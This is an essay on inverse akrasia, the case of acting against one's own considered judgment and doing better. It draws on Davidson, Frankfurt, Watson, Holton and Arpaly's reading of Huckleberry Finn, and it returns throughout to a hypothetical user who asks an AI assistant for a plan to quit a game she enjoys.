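# Inverse akrasia: when a person's disavowal of a habit is the mistake

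## What inverse akrasia is, and the user who raises the question

In the philosophy of action, inverse akrasia occurs when a person acts against her own judgment about what she should do and does something better instead. Akrasia is Greek for lack of mastery, and philosophers since Plato have mostly used the word for failures, such as having an extra drink or an affair one knows to be a bad idea. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder named the reversed case in 1999. The topic has practical importance today because people ask AI assistants to help them give up habits they enjoy, and it is natural to assume that the habit is the problem.

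Suppose a user called Nadia plays a farming game for an hour most evenings. She enjoys it and says so. She also calls it wasted time, and one night she asks an assistant for a strict plan to quit. When the assistant asks what harm the game has done, she reports none to her sleep, work or friendships. Her only stated objection is that the time is wasted.

### Considered judgment and akrasia

A considered judgment is a person's conclusion about what it would be best for her to do, all things considered. Philosophers usually call it her "better judgment" or "best judgment", which is misleading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, "better judgment" means a judgment about which option is better overall, not a superior judgment. It can be wrong like any other judgment.

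The "overall" matters too. One of the encyclopedia's examples is Jimmy, who orders chocolate mousse although he thinks dry cereal would be healthier. This isn't weakness of will, because he thinks the mousse is worse in one respect but better on the whole. If Nadia means only that her game produces nothing, she is in the same position and has no conflict to resolve.

Akrasia needs a real conflict. The standard definition comes from a 1970 essay by Donald Davidson (he called it "incontinence"). A person who does *b* acts akratically if and only if:

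- she does *b* intentionally;
- she believes that some other action, *a*, is open to her;
- she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a* than *b*.

Nadia is akratic if she opens the game on purpose, believes she could read or go for a walk instead, and judges even as she plays that one of those would be better. She does not have to be overwhelmed by desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes J. L. Austin's story of a college dinner where an ice-cream pudding is cut into one segment per diner. Austin is tempted and takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down, and remarks that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse". If Nadia could not stop playing, her trouble would be compulsion rather than akrasia.

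Llobera Trias retells an example of Davidson's in *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* (2017). A man lying in bed after a hard day realises that he has not brushed his teeth. He considers getting up, but concludes that, in the circumstances, it would be best to stay in bed and rest. Then he finds himself getting up, walking to the bathroom and brushing his teeth.

In this case, the person judges that comfort is better but follows the dutiful routine anyway. Davidson chose the case for that reason. In the essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he complains that earlier writers treated akrasia as a moral problem and overlooked people who give in to an excessive sense of duty even though they know the pleasant course is better. Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment, whether that judgment favors duty or pleasure.

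### What the word "inverse" adds

Arpaly and Schroeder introduced inverse akrasia in "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self", in a passage that Radoilska (2012) reproduces in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*. The passage starts with familiar failures, such as a dieter eating the cake or someone letting a lie slip out after resolving to tell an awkward truth. It then turns to cases where akrasia leads to "rightdoing", because the akratic act is "superior to the course of action recommended by the agent's best judgment". Arpaly and Schroeder call these cases inverse because they reverse what we expect of akrasia.

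In terms of Davidson's definition, this adds a fourth condition, that *b* really is better than *a*. Unlike the other three, which concern what the person intends, what she believes she could do, and what she judges, this condition concerns the merits of the options. So we can't tell whether Nadia's akrasia is ordinary or inverse from how sincerely she condemns her game or how guilty she feels. Her sincerity is evidence that she has a considered judgment, but we have to look at the evenings to find out whether that judgment is correct.

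The man with the toothbrush shows how the label can flip while his mind and his movements stay the same. Llobera Trias asks how he sees the matter once he has brushed, and suggests two continuations, neither of which is in Davidson. Perhaps the man feels defeated, because he has spent years fighting a perfectionism that he inherited from his parents and it has just beaten him again. Then it probably would have been better to stay in bed, and his akrasia is ordinary. Or perhaps he looks in the mirror and admits that his reasons for staying in bed were self-serving, in which case it is inverse. (The mirror version has a wrinkle. The man confesses that he knew all along that he should get up, and one may doubt that such a person ever judged otherwise. It would be cleaner if he had honestly forgotten his dentist's warning about a bad molar.)

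Llobera Trias also excludes luck, counting a case as inverse akrasia only if whatever moved the person is also what makes the act better. Suppose a man decides to go to the gym but stays at home out of laziness, and that night the changing-room roof falls in. His case doesn't count, because staying at home was better for a reason that had nothing to do with his laziness. This restriction seems sensible, and Nadia's case could meet it. She is drawn to the game because it is pleasant and restful, and if the evenings are good for her, that is presumably why.

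Aristotle discusses Neoptolemus, the young prince in Sophocles' *Philoctetes* who agrees to a dishonest scheme at Odysseus's urging and then cannot go through with it. Arpaly and Schroeder call this perhaps the earliest recorded case of inverse akrasia. For Aristotle, as Radoilska reads him, it isn't akrasia at all, because akrasia is by definition shameful. The akratic person has judged correctly and fails to act on that judgment. Aristotle also thought that counting such cases as akrasia led to a sophism. If a fool who takes good things for bad is also too weak to act on his opinions, he will do good things, and it will follow that folly combined with weakness amounts to virtue.

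Part of this is a disagreement over what "akrasia" means, and the contemporary definition settles it by dropping Aristotle's requirement that the judgment be correct. But the sophism still has some point, because an act can be better than the judgment against it without the person being in good order. Radoilska, drawing on Aristotle, observes that akratic enjoyment is incomplete because anticipated shame is already mixed into it. That would be true for Nadia even if her evenings were entirely worthwhile. If her judgment is the mistake, spending an hour with the turnips and feeling guilty is better than not spending it, but spending it without guilt would be better still.

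### Three readings of Nadia

Nadia may be right about the habit. She reports no harm, but an evening habit can keep people from doing something else without their noticing. Perhaps she has wanted for years to learn the piano, and the hour after dinner is the only time she has for it. If so, she is akratic in the ordinary way and needs a strict plan.

She may also be wrong that the hour is wasted. It may be good rest with almost no downside, and she may dismiss it because she has come to value only hours that produce something. In that case her playing is inverse akrasia, and the plan would help her act on a mistake. Arpaly's chemistry student Emily is in the same position with far more at stake, since she believes she should finish a doctorate that she has good reason to leave.

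Or there may be no akrasia here, because Nadia is torn or keeps changing her mind. Akrasia requires a person to act against a judgment she holds at the time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, someone who acts against a judgment that she used to hold has only changed her mind. Suppose that at eight o'clock Nadia thinks an hour of farming is a fine way to end the day, and at eleven she thinks it was a waste. Then she never plays against her judgment. Her judgment keeps changing, and the assistant is hearing the view she holds at eleven.

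She may also have no overall verdict, only a list of points on each side. Or "I ought to quit" may report other people's opinion. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare called this the "inverted-commas" use of "ought", in which the speaker means that most people, or the people whose views carry weight, would say she ought to. Hare held that in every apparent case of akrasia, the person either uses "ought" this way or is unable to do otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is hard to believe that this is true of all cases, and Austin's example of the second helping of pudding makes it harder. But the inverted-commas reading is quite plausible for some people who call their hobbies a waste of time.

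In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) describes Chris, who arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that most people there are naked. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps the trunks on. He chooses freely and intentionally, but never weighs the merits of keeping them on. Owens argues that much of what we do from habit is like this, and that we control it by judging whether the habit is a good one to have rather than by judging each occasion. If Nadia sits down to her game in the same way, she may well form no view about playing tonight. She has only disavowed the habit, which means she has judged that she should not have it. That may not amount to judging that tonight's hour is a mistake, since a person can consistently think that she plays too much and that the evening after a funeral is a good time to play.

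The difference matters in practice because someone who is torn needs to make up her mind before a strict plan, or a defence of farming games, is much use to her. A strict plan would skip that step and commit her to what philosophers call a resolution, an intention formed to withstand an inclination she expects to feel later. Once Nadia has made one, she no longer considers what she thinks at eight o'clock, which is fine if she judges better at eleven but unfortunate if she is just tired by then.

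### Better in what sense?

Most of the famous examples are moral. The best known is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a runaway slave, but fails to do it. Some philosophers build the moral element into the definition. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes inverse akrasia as the case of a person who deserves praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons, even though her considered judgment was that she did wrong. Nadia's turnips would not earn her that kind of praise. Her question is about her own good, which Arpaly and Schroeder's wording covers because it requires only a "superior" course of action. In *Akrasia*, a lecture handout, Holton (2009) uses the toothbrush example to draw the same distinction between what a person judges morally best and what she judges best in other ways.

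Cases about a person's own good are easier in that the stakes are lower and nobody else gets hurt, but they are harder to judge. Anyone who calls a case inverse relies on her own values to decide which act was better. Llobera Trias takes this worry from the philosopher Manuel Vargas and calls it the problem of projection. We can be confident in relying on our values about slavery, but an outsider's taste in evenings counts for much less in deciding how Nadia should spend the hour after dinner, and Nadia has most of the evidence.

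It also depends on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers commonly sort the answers into three families. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. It tends to favour Nadia's evenings, since she enjoys them and the only suffering she mentions is her own disapproval. Desire theories hold that life goes well for people to the extent that they get what they want. These theories tend to support both sides, because Nadia wants to play and also has a second-order desire (a desire about her own desires) to stop wanting to. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These theories tend to assign little value to an hour of virtual farming unless play or rest is on the list.

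These theories differ less than they seem to, because applying any of them means comparing the game with whatever would replace it. Nadia doesn't say in her message what that would be. If she would spend the free hour at the piano, a hedonist might well tell her to quit, as long as she came to love playing. But it is hard to see how any of the theories would support quitting if she would spend the hour scrolling through the news in a bad mood.

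### What an adviser may say

Even if the evenings are in fact good for Nadia, it doesn't follow that an adviser should tell her so. A colleague can see that your plan to move to the coast is a mistake and still have no business raising it over lunch. Conversely, a good doctor should sometimes question a patient's decision, even one that turns out to be sound. Whether Nadia's habit is better than her judgment depends on her life, but whether someone may say so also depends on what she asked for, how much the adviser knows about her, and what happens if the adviser is wrong.

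Nadia asked only how to quit the game. An assistant that responded with reasons to keep playing would be defending the habit based on a few lines of text. If she was right about the game, it would be talking her out of a good decision with arguments that part of her hoped to hear. If she was wrong and the assistant just writes a plan for quitting, she loses a pleasant hour a day, and she may well take the plan as agreement that the hour was worthless.

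## The view that a person's considered judgment should be followed

Most people who hear about Nadia's evenings will side with her judgment against her habit, and a long line of philosophers would agree with them. These philosophers claim that a person who has reached a conclusion about what to do goes wrong in some way if she neither acts on it nor reconsiders it. They can hold this without claiming that considered judgments are always right.

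The simplest argument for this view starts from the fact that people who ask themselves what it would be best to do are usually trying to decide what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Bratman's point that if the conclusion had no special role, working out what would be best would be like working out what would be chic, which matters only to people who care about being chic. It is hard to think of one's own judgments that way. If Nadia concluded that she should stop playing and then asked why that should affect what she does, we would wonder what she took her conclusion to mean.

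This leaves open where the judgment gets its authority. Perhaps it is more truly hers than the desire it opposes.

### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt developed a version of that idea in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He begins with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a man curious about heroin craving might want to feel it without wanting it to make him take any heroin. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, which he calls second-order volitions. If a man has a second-order volition in favour of his desire to concentrate on his work, he already has some inclination to work and wants to act on it.

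Frankfurt's main example is a pair of drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. One of them, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may have the same conflicting desires, and he may be clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire prevails. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons.

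The unwilling addict identifies himself with the desire to refrain, and withdraws himself from the craving, by forming a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks this is why the addict can sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, although the craving is literally his too. Unlike the wanton, who has no stake in which desire prevails, the addict is defeated when he acts on the craving.

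Nadia's conflict is structured like an addict's, although she isn't an addict and nothing she says suggests that she is unable to stop. She wants both to play and to quit, and by asking for a strict plan she seems to side with quitting. If so, Frankfurt's account implies that an adviser who talks her into playing is supporting a desire she has withdrawn from.

Frankfurt concedes that a person's second-order desires can conflict, and that until she resolves the conflict she may have no second-order volition at all. If Nadia wants to be someone who uses her time well and also someone who can relax, and hasn't resolved the conflict, an adviser has nothing settled to defer to. Frankfurt also admits in a footnote that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, without seriously considering what is at stake. So even if his account explains why Nadia's disavowal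 is her own, it gives us no reason to think the disavowal is wise.

### Watson on valuing and desiring

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, doubts that Frankfurt has explained even the first part, because a second-order volition is only another desire. If Nadia wants to play and also wants to read, giving her a further desire about those desires "is just to increase the number of contenders". It doesn't explain why the higher desire should win, since she might be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. Adding a third-order desire to support it would raise the same question again.

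Frankfurt anticipated this objection and answered that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to work has decided that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to form a desire of a still higher order doesn't explain what is special about the one where the man stopped. He adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary.

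Watson distinguishes valuing something, which is thinking it good, from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even value that sportsmanship outweighs. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good and defensible life. Her values and her factual beliefs together produce her judgments about what to do, all things considered.

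Watson's picture gives considered judgment an authority that an extra desire couldn't have, because a person's values are the standpoint from which she assesses everything else. She can reject some of them, but only on the basis of others she keeps, and if she rejected them all she would have no point of view left. Watson's picture also seems closer to how people think. When Nadia complains that the hour is wasted, she is judging the hour, and she probably hasn't asked which of her desires she would like to act on.

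Watson also offers a reason to trust judgments made when a person is not tempted. Some desires affect a person's evaluations, so that she thinks the object worthwhile only while she wants it. We should discount Nadia's good opinion of her game if she holds it only when she is eager to play, but take it more seriously if she also holds it on a Saturday morning, when she has no wish to play.

But Watson's account doesn't protect every disavowal. A woman raised to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it when she no longer sees any justification for staying married. She may feel guilty and describe the feeling in moral terms. Watson denies that this aversion is one of her values, because it persists independently of her judgment, much as hunger does. If Nadia's talk of wasted time expresses a similar aversion, it lacks the authority Watson gives to values.

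He also contrasts a celibate who thinks sex is worth something but abstinence would be more fulfilling with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Following considered judgment is much easier to defend for people like the celibate, who has weighed what he is giving up, than for people like the other man, who sees no loss. It would help to know whether Nadia considered her enjoyment before she decided that the hour was wasted.

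### How akrasia can be possible and still irrational

Suppose that Nadia's judgment really does express her values. It remains to explain what is irrational about acting against it, and Davidson's essay gives the classic answer. It begins with a puzzle about how akrasia can happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Davidson finds two principles plausible:

- If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
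- If a person judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together these seem to imply that nobody ever intentionally does what she judges to be worse. Yet Davidson was certain that people do. He resolves this by arguing that "judging better" can mean several things, which we can see by following Nadia's reasoning as she chooses between her game and a book.

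1. She starts with judgments in the light of particular reasons. In light of the fact that the game is restful, playing is better than reading. In light of the fact that she would learn something from the book, reading is better than playing. Davidson calls these *prima facie* judgments. They are consistent with each other, and neither commits her to an overall verdict.
2. She then puts the reasons together. In light of everything she considers relevant, reading is better than playing. This is her all-things-considered judgment. It takes in more than the earlier ones, but it has the same form, since it still says only what a body of reasons supports.
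3. If all goes well, she concludes that reading is better than playing, with no "in light of" attached. This is an unconditional or "all-out" judgment. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, Davidson treats such judgments as equivalent to intentions.

The akratic person takes the second step but not the third. The encyclopedia compares her to Hercule Poirot, who can think that the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Nadia thinks that her reasons favour reading, but she doesn't conclude that reading is better. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, adds that on Davidson's account she accepts the opposite unconditional judgment, that playing is better, and acts on it. This is consistent with both of Davidson's principles, because they apply only to unconditional judgments.

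So Nadia doesn't contradict herself by thinking both that her reasons favour reading and that playing is better. But she has no good excuse for failing to conclude that reading is better. Poirot may be waiting for more evidence, whereas Nadia has already considered everything she thinks is relevant. On Davidson's account, she violates the principle of continence, which requires a person to "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". He regards this as a requirement of rationality rather than a law of logic, so akrasia is always irrational but still possible, because people can and do fail to meet the requirement.

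On Davidson's account, Nadia has a reason to play, which is that it is restful. She lacks a reason to play *rather than* read, because she has already taken the restfulness into account and decided that it isn't enough. If someone asks why she is playing instead of reading, she can't give an answer that she would accept as sufficient. In Davidson's phrase, she finds in her own behaviour "something essentially surd", meaning something she can't make sense of.

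Most philosophers who have since written about akrasia think Davidson didn't fully explain how it is possible. Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, yet he is drinking. He seems to have reached the unconditional judgment that abstaining is best, and Davidson has to say that he hasn't. This is a serious problem for Davidson's explanation, but much less of one for the principle of continence. If Sam has concluded outright that he should stop, the case for calling his drinking irrational looks stronger.

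### Keeping a resolution

Davidson's principle concerns what a person judges at the time she acts, which leaves a loophole for someone who changes her mind just before giving in. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, describes someone who has decided against a second helping of ice cream but whose attention keeps returning to the freezer. She remembers that she skipped a helping last week, concludes that she has earned this one, and eats it. She isn't akratic, because by then she judges that eating it is best, yet she looks like a textbook case of weak will.

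Richard Holton argues that a weak-willed person unreasonably abandons a resolution, whether or not she still thinks she should have kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a runner who resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, partly because she expects to feel lazy by then. If she stays in on Tuesday because she feels lazy, we can accuse her of weakness of will, but not if she stays in because she has broken her leg. A diner who dithers between the soup and the salad isn't weak-willed either, because she didn't choose the salad to guard against wanting soup.

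The psychologist George Ainslie's work suggests why people need resolutions. He argues that the pull of a reward grows disproportionately as the reward gets close. On Tuesday a man may prefer to wake up sober the following Monday, and then find on Sunday evening that his preference reverses as he walks into the bar. A resolution lets him make the decision on Tuesday. (The example involves a known cost on Monday morning. Nadia hasn't mentioned any such cost, so it is less clear which of her preferences is the distorted one.)

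Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve as a rational capacity separate from the capacities to judge what is best and to decide accordingly. They imagine a diner who struggles with a menu and finally settles on the salmon. While he waits, he sees delicious dishes going to other tables. He will be strongly tempted to revise his judgment, but the new one may be no more reliable than the old one, and changing the order means fuss and embarrassment. He would do better not to reconsider, since the more he thinks about what he is missing, the less likely he is to enjoy his salmon.

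Tenenbaum doubts that Holton has found a separate kind of irrationality. He describes a man with anorexic tendencies who could eat any amount of dessert without harming his health or figure, but who resolves never to eat it. When a dessert arrives, the man reconsiders, decides that he should enjoy himself more, and eats. This doesn't seem irrational, since the resolution was a bad one and he dropped it for a good reason. In other cases, a person has concluded that he can't trust his own thinking in front of a dessert and then trusts it anyway. He is irrational, but this is ordinary akrasia, because he acts against his judgment about when to deliberate.

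Tenenbaum's objection seems right, though limited. Holton had also claimed that his account captures what ordinary people mean by weakness of will, and Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that he later became less sure of this. But Nadia can take the practical advice without settling the dispute. If she knows she reasons badly about the game at eight o'clock, both Holton and Tenenbaum give her grounds not to reopen the question then.

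In a 2006 paper, Alison McIntyre argues that when a person abandons a resolution because of the very inclination she designed it to defeat, her technique of self-management has failed. This is a defect in how she has managed her own conduct, whatever we think of the resolution or the act. McIntyre had previously been one of the critics, arguing in 1990 that akrasia need not be irrational. Stroud and Svirsky read the 2006 paper as an implicit criticism of her earlier neglect of procedure.

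McIntyre doesn't conclude that abandoning a resolution is always irrational. In a limiting case from Holton, someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after a day has an enormous desire to drink. Holton is reluctant to call the person weak-willed for drinking at that point, and thinks the fault would lie in persisting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of McIntyre's approach, drinking is still a small blemish, because an attempt at self-management has failed, but holding out would be a far worse failure of rationality. Yao considers strength of will an "executive" virtue, like diligence or efficiency, that a person can have without being prudent. On her view, someone who lasted both days could be both strong-willed and foolish.

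The case of the two days without water suggests that a resolution gets most of its authority from the judgment behind it. McIntyre makes a related point about the word "weak" with the example of a newlywed who has resolved not to look at attractive strangers and catches herself glancing at one on the bus. Whether we call her weak-willed depends on whether we think she should have made the resolution. McIntyre says that to use the label is "to choose sides". Likewise, anyone who calls Nadia weak-willed for opening her game has already assumed that her resolution was worth keeping.

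McIntyre also compares people who give in honestly with people who first talk themselves into it. If akrasia were always irrational and rationalising were a lesser fault, we would have an incentive to rationalise. She thinks that the honest failure is typically the better one, and that staying clear-headed about one's reasons while giving in "can constitute a modest accomplishment". If Nadia is going to play tonight, McIntyre would rather she admitted that she thinks she shouldn't than invented an excuse. This is sound advice about self-deception, but a little discouraging for Nadia, whose only known problem is that she disapproves of herself.

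### When the act turns out well

Tamar Schapiro (2021) thinks that calling weak-willed action a mistake in deliberation understates the fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she draws on Kant and describes an inclination as a kind of "feeling like it" that affects a person's "inner animal", an instinctive part of her that responds to the world before she has decided anything. She then has to decide what to make of the inclination. On this view, a weak-willed person doesn't decide at all. She abandons her "post as deliberator" and lets herself act as if she were only the animal. Schapiro calls this bad faith, because nobody can really get rid of the burden of deciding.

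If Schapiro is right, Nadia's playing doesn't express a competing opinion about how to spend the evening, and an adviser who defends the habit isn't defending a view that Nadia reached in some other way. That would be a strong argument for listening only to her judgment. Schapiro's description is plausible for Sam and his bottle, but less so for Austin's diner, who calmly takes his extra pudding, or for Davidson's man, who gets out of bed to brush his teeth.

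Critics of the whole approach ask why Nadia should count as irrational if her judgment is wrong and she has most reason to play.

Defenders can accept that she does the better thing. Their main reply is that an act may turn out well and still come from faulty practical reasoning. Someone who acts against her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do has reasoned badly, even if that conclusion was mistaken. Similarly, an auditor who signs off accounts she believes to be false does her job badly, even if the accounts turn out to be accurate and no harm results. Cohen and Handfield report that Michael Smith takes this line about Emily, the chemistry student. On his view, even if she is "globally rational" to abandon her doctorate against her judgment, doing so involves "local irrationality".

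Arpaly answers that a best judgment is just another belief, with no privileged role. I think many defenders would agree that the strongest response concerns what a person can do with that thought while she is making up her mind.

Nadia can suspect that her judgment is mistaken, but to check, she has to look at her reasons again, and whatever she concludes will be her new considered judgment. She can't use the advice "act against your judgment when it is wrong", because she can only identify those occasions by judging. Cohen and Handfield have some sympathy with Arpaly, but they too note that it is controversial whether people can coherently see themselves as rational agents while blithely acting on emotions they judge to be irrational.

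This is a good argument that something is wrong with Nadia when she plays against her judgment. It doesn't show that she should quit, because she could also remove the conflict by finding good reasons to change her mind about the game.

### Nadia's disavowal as an instruction

On this view, an assistant should treat Nadia's disavowal as her instruction and write the plan she asked for. One reason is that she is answerable for the disavowal, since she has given grounds for it and could defend or withdraw it if challenged. Her liking for the game is also hers, but she isn't offering it as a reason to do anything. If the assistant argued for the game, it would be siding with an inclination she had asked for help overruling.

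Nadia plays her game most evenings, so one might object that her behaviour is as good a guide to her real opinion as her words are. Tenenbaum responds by imagining that he is a divorce lawyer who knows he must not gossip about a famous client, tells a salacious story about her at a party, and regrets it immediately. We could say that he changed his mind while he told the story. But then he would have dropped a well-grounded judgment for reasons he knew to be bad, and returned to it a moment later with no new evidence. It is simpler to say that he acted against his judgment. The argument works best when the judgment is stable and rests on good reasons, as the lawyer's does. Nadia's single objection to her game is much weaker evidence of such a judgment, so an assistant might reasonably ask whether she has thought this for long.

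The other reason to follow her judgment is that the assistant then doesn't have to guess from one short message whether the evenings are good for her. If it writes the plan and her judgment was wrong, she has made a mistake about her own evenings, and she can correct it by opening the game again.

Holton's account also applies to the following night. Suppose Nadia writes at eight o'clock that she has had a hard day and wonders whether the plan could start tomorrow. If she adopted the plan to get past this very moment, an assistant that agrees is giving her an excuse like the one about last week's ice cream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that external support may help people more than resisting temptation on the spot, and an assistant could provide that support by holding her to the plan. It would be different if she wrote that her niece was visiting and wanted to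 see the farm, because she didn't make the plan with that in mind. The assistant would also have good reason to question the resolution itself if she had asked for help going two days without water, but giving up a farming game carries no comparable risk.

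## Huckleberry Finn, and praise for acting against one's conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck protects a man who is escaping from slavery, while believing that he is doing wrong. Most readers admire him for it. If they are right to, then something in Huck other than his considered judgment was responding to good reasons, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about what it was. The novel is the standard challenge to defenders of considered judgment, who can accept that people sometimes do better by acting against theirs as long as they can attribute this to luck.

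### On the raft

The story takes place in the 1830s or 1840s. As Clarke (2020) recounts in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Huck is a white boy of 13 or 14 who is running away from a violent father. Jim is running away from Miss Watson, who owns him and was about to sell him down the river, far from his wife and children. They drift down the Mississippi on a raft, and in chapter 16 they think they are close to Cairo, in the free state of Illinois. Jim excitedly says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and if their owner won't sell, he will get an abolitionist to steal them.

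Huck is horrified, because he regards helping a slave escape as theft, as does everyone he grew up with. He asks himself what Miss Watson did to him to deserve this, looks for an excuse to keep quiet, and finds none. He resolves to paddle ashore and tell, and at once feels "easy and happy, and light as a feather".

Jim calls affectionately after the canoe, reminding Huck of his promise not to tell. Fifty yards on, Huck meets two armed men hunting runaways. They ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white, then keeps them away by pretending the man is his father and has smallpox.

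Huck returns to the raft feeling "bad and low", sure that he has done wrong and that his upbringing is to blame. Then he asks himself whether he would feel better if he had given Jim up, and decides he would feel just as bad. Since doing right is more trouble and feels no better, he gives up on the question and decides to do whatever comes handiest from then on.

In chapter 31 Huck faces the same conflict again. Slave hunters have caught Jim, and Huck writes a letter to tell Miss Watson where Jim is. He feels washed clean of sin. But then he remembers how good Jim was to him on the river, and he tears up the letter, believing that he will go to hell for it.

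### Sympathy or recognition

Jonathan Bennett brought Huck into philosophy in a 1974 paper. He describes a conflict between the bad morality Huck has learned from his society and Huck's sympathy for Jim. Bennett uses "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, including pity for someone who is lonely and reluctance to make someone miserable. He insists that these are feelings, not judgments about what one ought to do. So on Bennett's reading, all of Huck's moral thinking favours turning Jim in, but Huck acts on his sympathy instead. Bennett thinks that checking our principles against our sympathies is one way to revise them, though he doesn't conclude that we should always follow our sympathies.

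Arpaly (2002) argues in *Moral Worth* that reading Huck as merely soft-hearted gives him too little credit. On that reading, his reaction was like people's fondness for animals with big eyes. He wasn't acting for a reason, and he would be a racist boy who happened to do something good.

Arpaly proposes another version of the story, in which Huck is the opposite of people who hold liberal opinions but cross the road when they see someone of a different race. He is racist in his opinions but more egalitarian in his gut reactions. On the raft he keeps noticing that Jim talks as he does, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He never thinks about what this implies, but it changes how he treats Jim. In chapter 15, for example, he finds himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable for someone who really saw Jim as less than human. When the slave hunters ask their question,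 Huck is reluctant to answer largely because he has come to see Jim as a person. He therefore acts for a reason without recognising it, because a fact that supports what he does is moving him. Arpaly stresses that Huck doesn't believe, even at the back of his mind, that he is doing right.

Huck's case has everyday parallels. Arpaly describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. Most of us would call him a kind person who is bad at abstract thinking rather than a selfish person who keeps doing kind things by accident.

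Kleist (2009), in *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic*, adds a real case. A white boy of 14 in the American South had harassed a black boy at his school for weeks. Then he began to see the boy as just a kid, defended him against the others, and apologised to him. When a researcher asked why he had changed, he could say only that the black boy always behaved himself, whatever people did to him, and that he had felt something in himself begin to change. Kleist thinks Huck's empathy worked in a similar way. The match isn't perfect, because a boy who apologises has presumably started to think that he was wrong, but the case suggests that people can respond to someone's humanity before they have any theory about it.

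### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Arpaly's reading of Huck depends on a distinction between how good an act is and how much credit the person deserves for it. If two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one from compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it, their gifts are equally good, but we don't admire them equally. Arpaly's test has two parts:

- A person deserves moral praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right.
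- Other things being equal, she deserves more praise the more deeply she cares about those reasons.

Kant's grocer fails the first part because he charges fair prices for the sake of a reputation that is good for business. Arpaly asks us to imagine a world in which an invisible hand makes greed a perfectly reliable guide to fair pricing. Even there, the grocer's honesty would seem accidental. He is like someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

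Ron is an extremist who thinks that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but she is Jewish, so he doesn't. His considered judgment that he shouldn't kill her is correct and, unlike the grocer, he follows it because he wants to do what is right. Yet he gets no credit either, because Tamara's being Jewish has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her.

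Ron wants to do right but doesn't respond to what makes acts right. Huck does respond to it, even though he doesn't think his act is right. If Arpaly is correct, a sincere wish to obey one's conscience is neither enough for praise nor necessary for it. This is a problem for the view that people act well only when they act on their considered judgment. This argument doesn't show that Huck is *rational*, which Arpaly argues separately.

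The second part of the test explains why some lapses into decency don't deserve praise. Joseph Goebbels complained in his diaries of attacks of "weakness of will", by which he meant compassion for the Nazis' victims. Arpaly imagines that one evening, worn out, he gives in and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, for the same sort of reason that moved Huck. She doesn't think he deserves praise, because he normally overcomes his compassion as easily as a polite person resists the urge to be rude at a family dinner, and he gives up little by this gesture. Arpaly judges how much people care by what they notice, what distresses them and how much it takes to stop them. Huck protects Jim even though he expects people to despise him as an abolitionist.

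### The whole self

Arpaly had already discussed Huck with Timothy Schroeder in their 1999 paper. Philosophers who follow Frankfurt or Watson identify a person's real self with what she endorses or values on reflection. By that standard, Huck's real self is the one that resolves to turn Jim in, and his kindness is foreign to it. Few readers see him that way. Arpaly and Schroeder propose that we judge people by their "whole self" instead.

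As Kleist explains the theory, a person deserves more praise for a good act when the motives behind it are better integrated into her personality. A belief or desire is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with her other beliefs and desires. Huck's attachment to Jim runs deeper than his opinions about slavery, so acting on it reflects well on him. The attachment isn't perfectly integrated, since he also thinks he ought to give Jim up. Presumably he would deserve even more praise if he didn't think so.

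The theory seems a sensible way to treat people whose convictions and feelings conflict, because it doesn't assume in advance that their convictions represent who they really are. But it is hard to apply because it requires working out how deep a desire goes, and repeatedly acting on a desire isn't enough to show that.

### The final chapters

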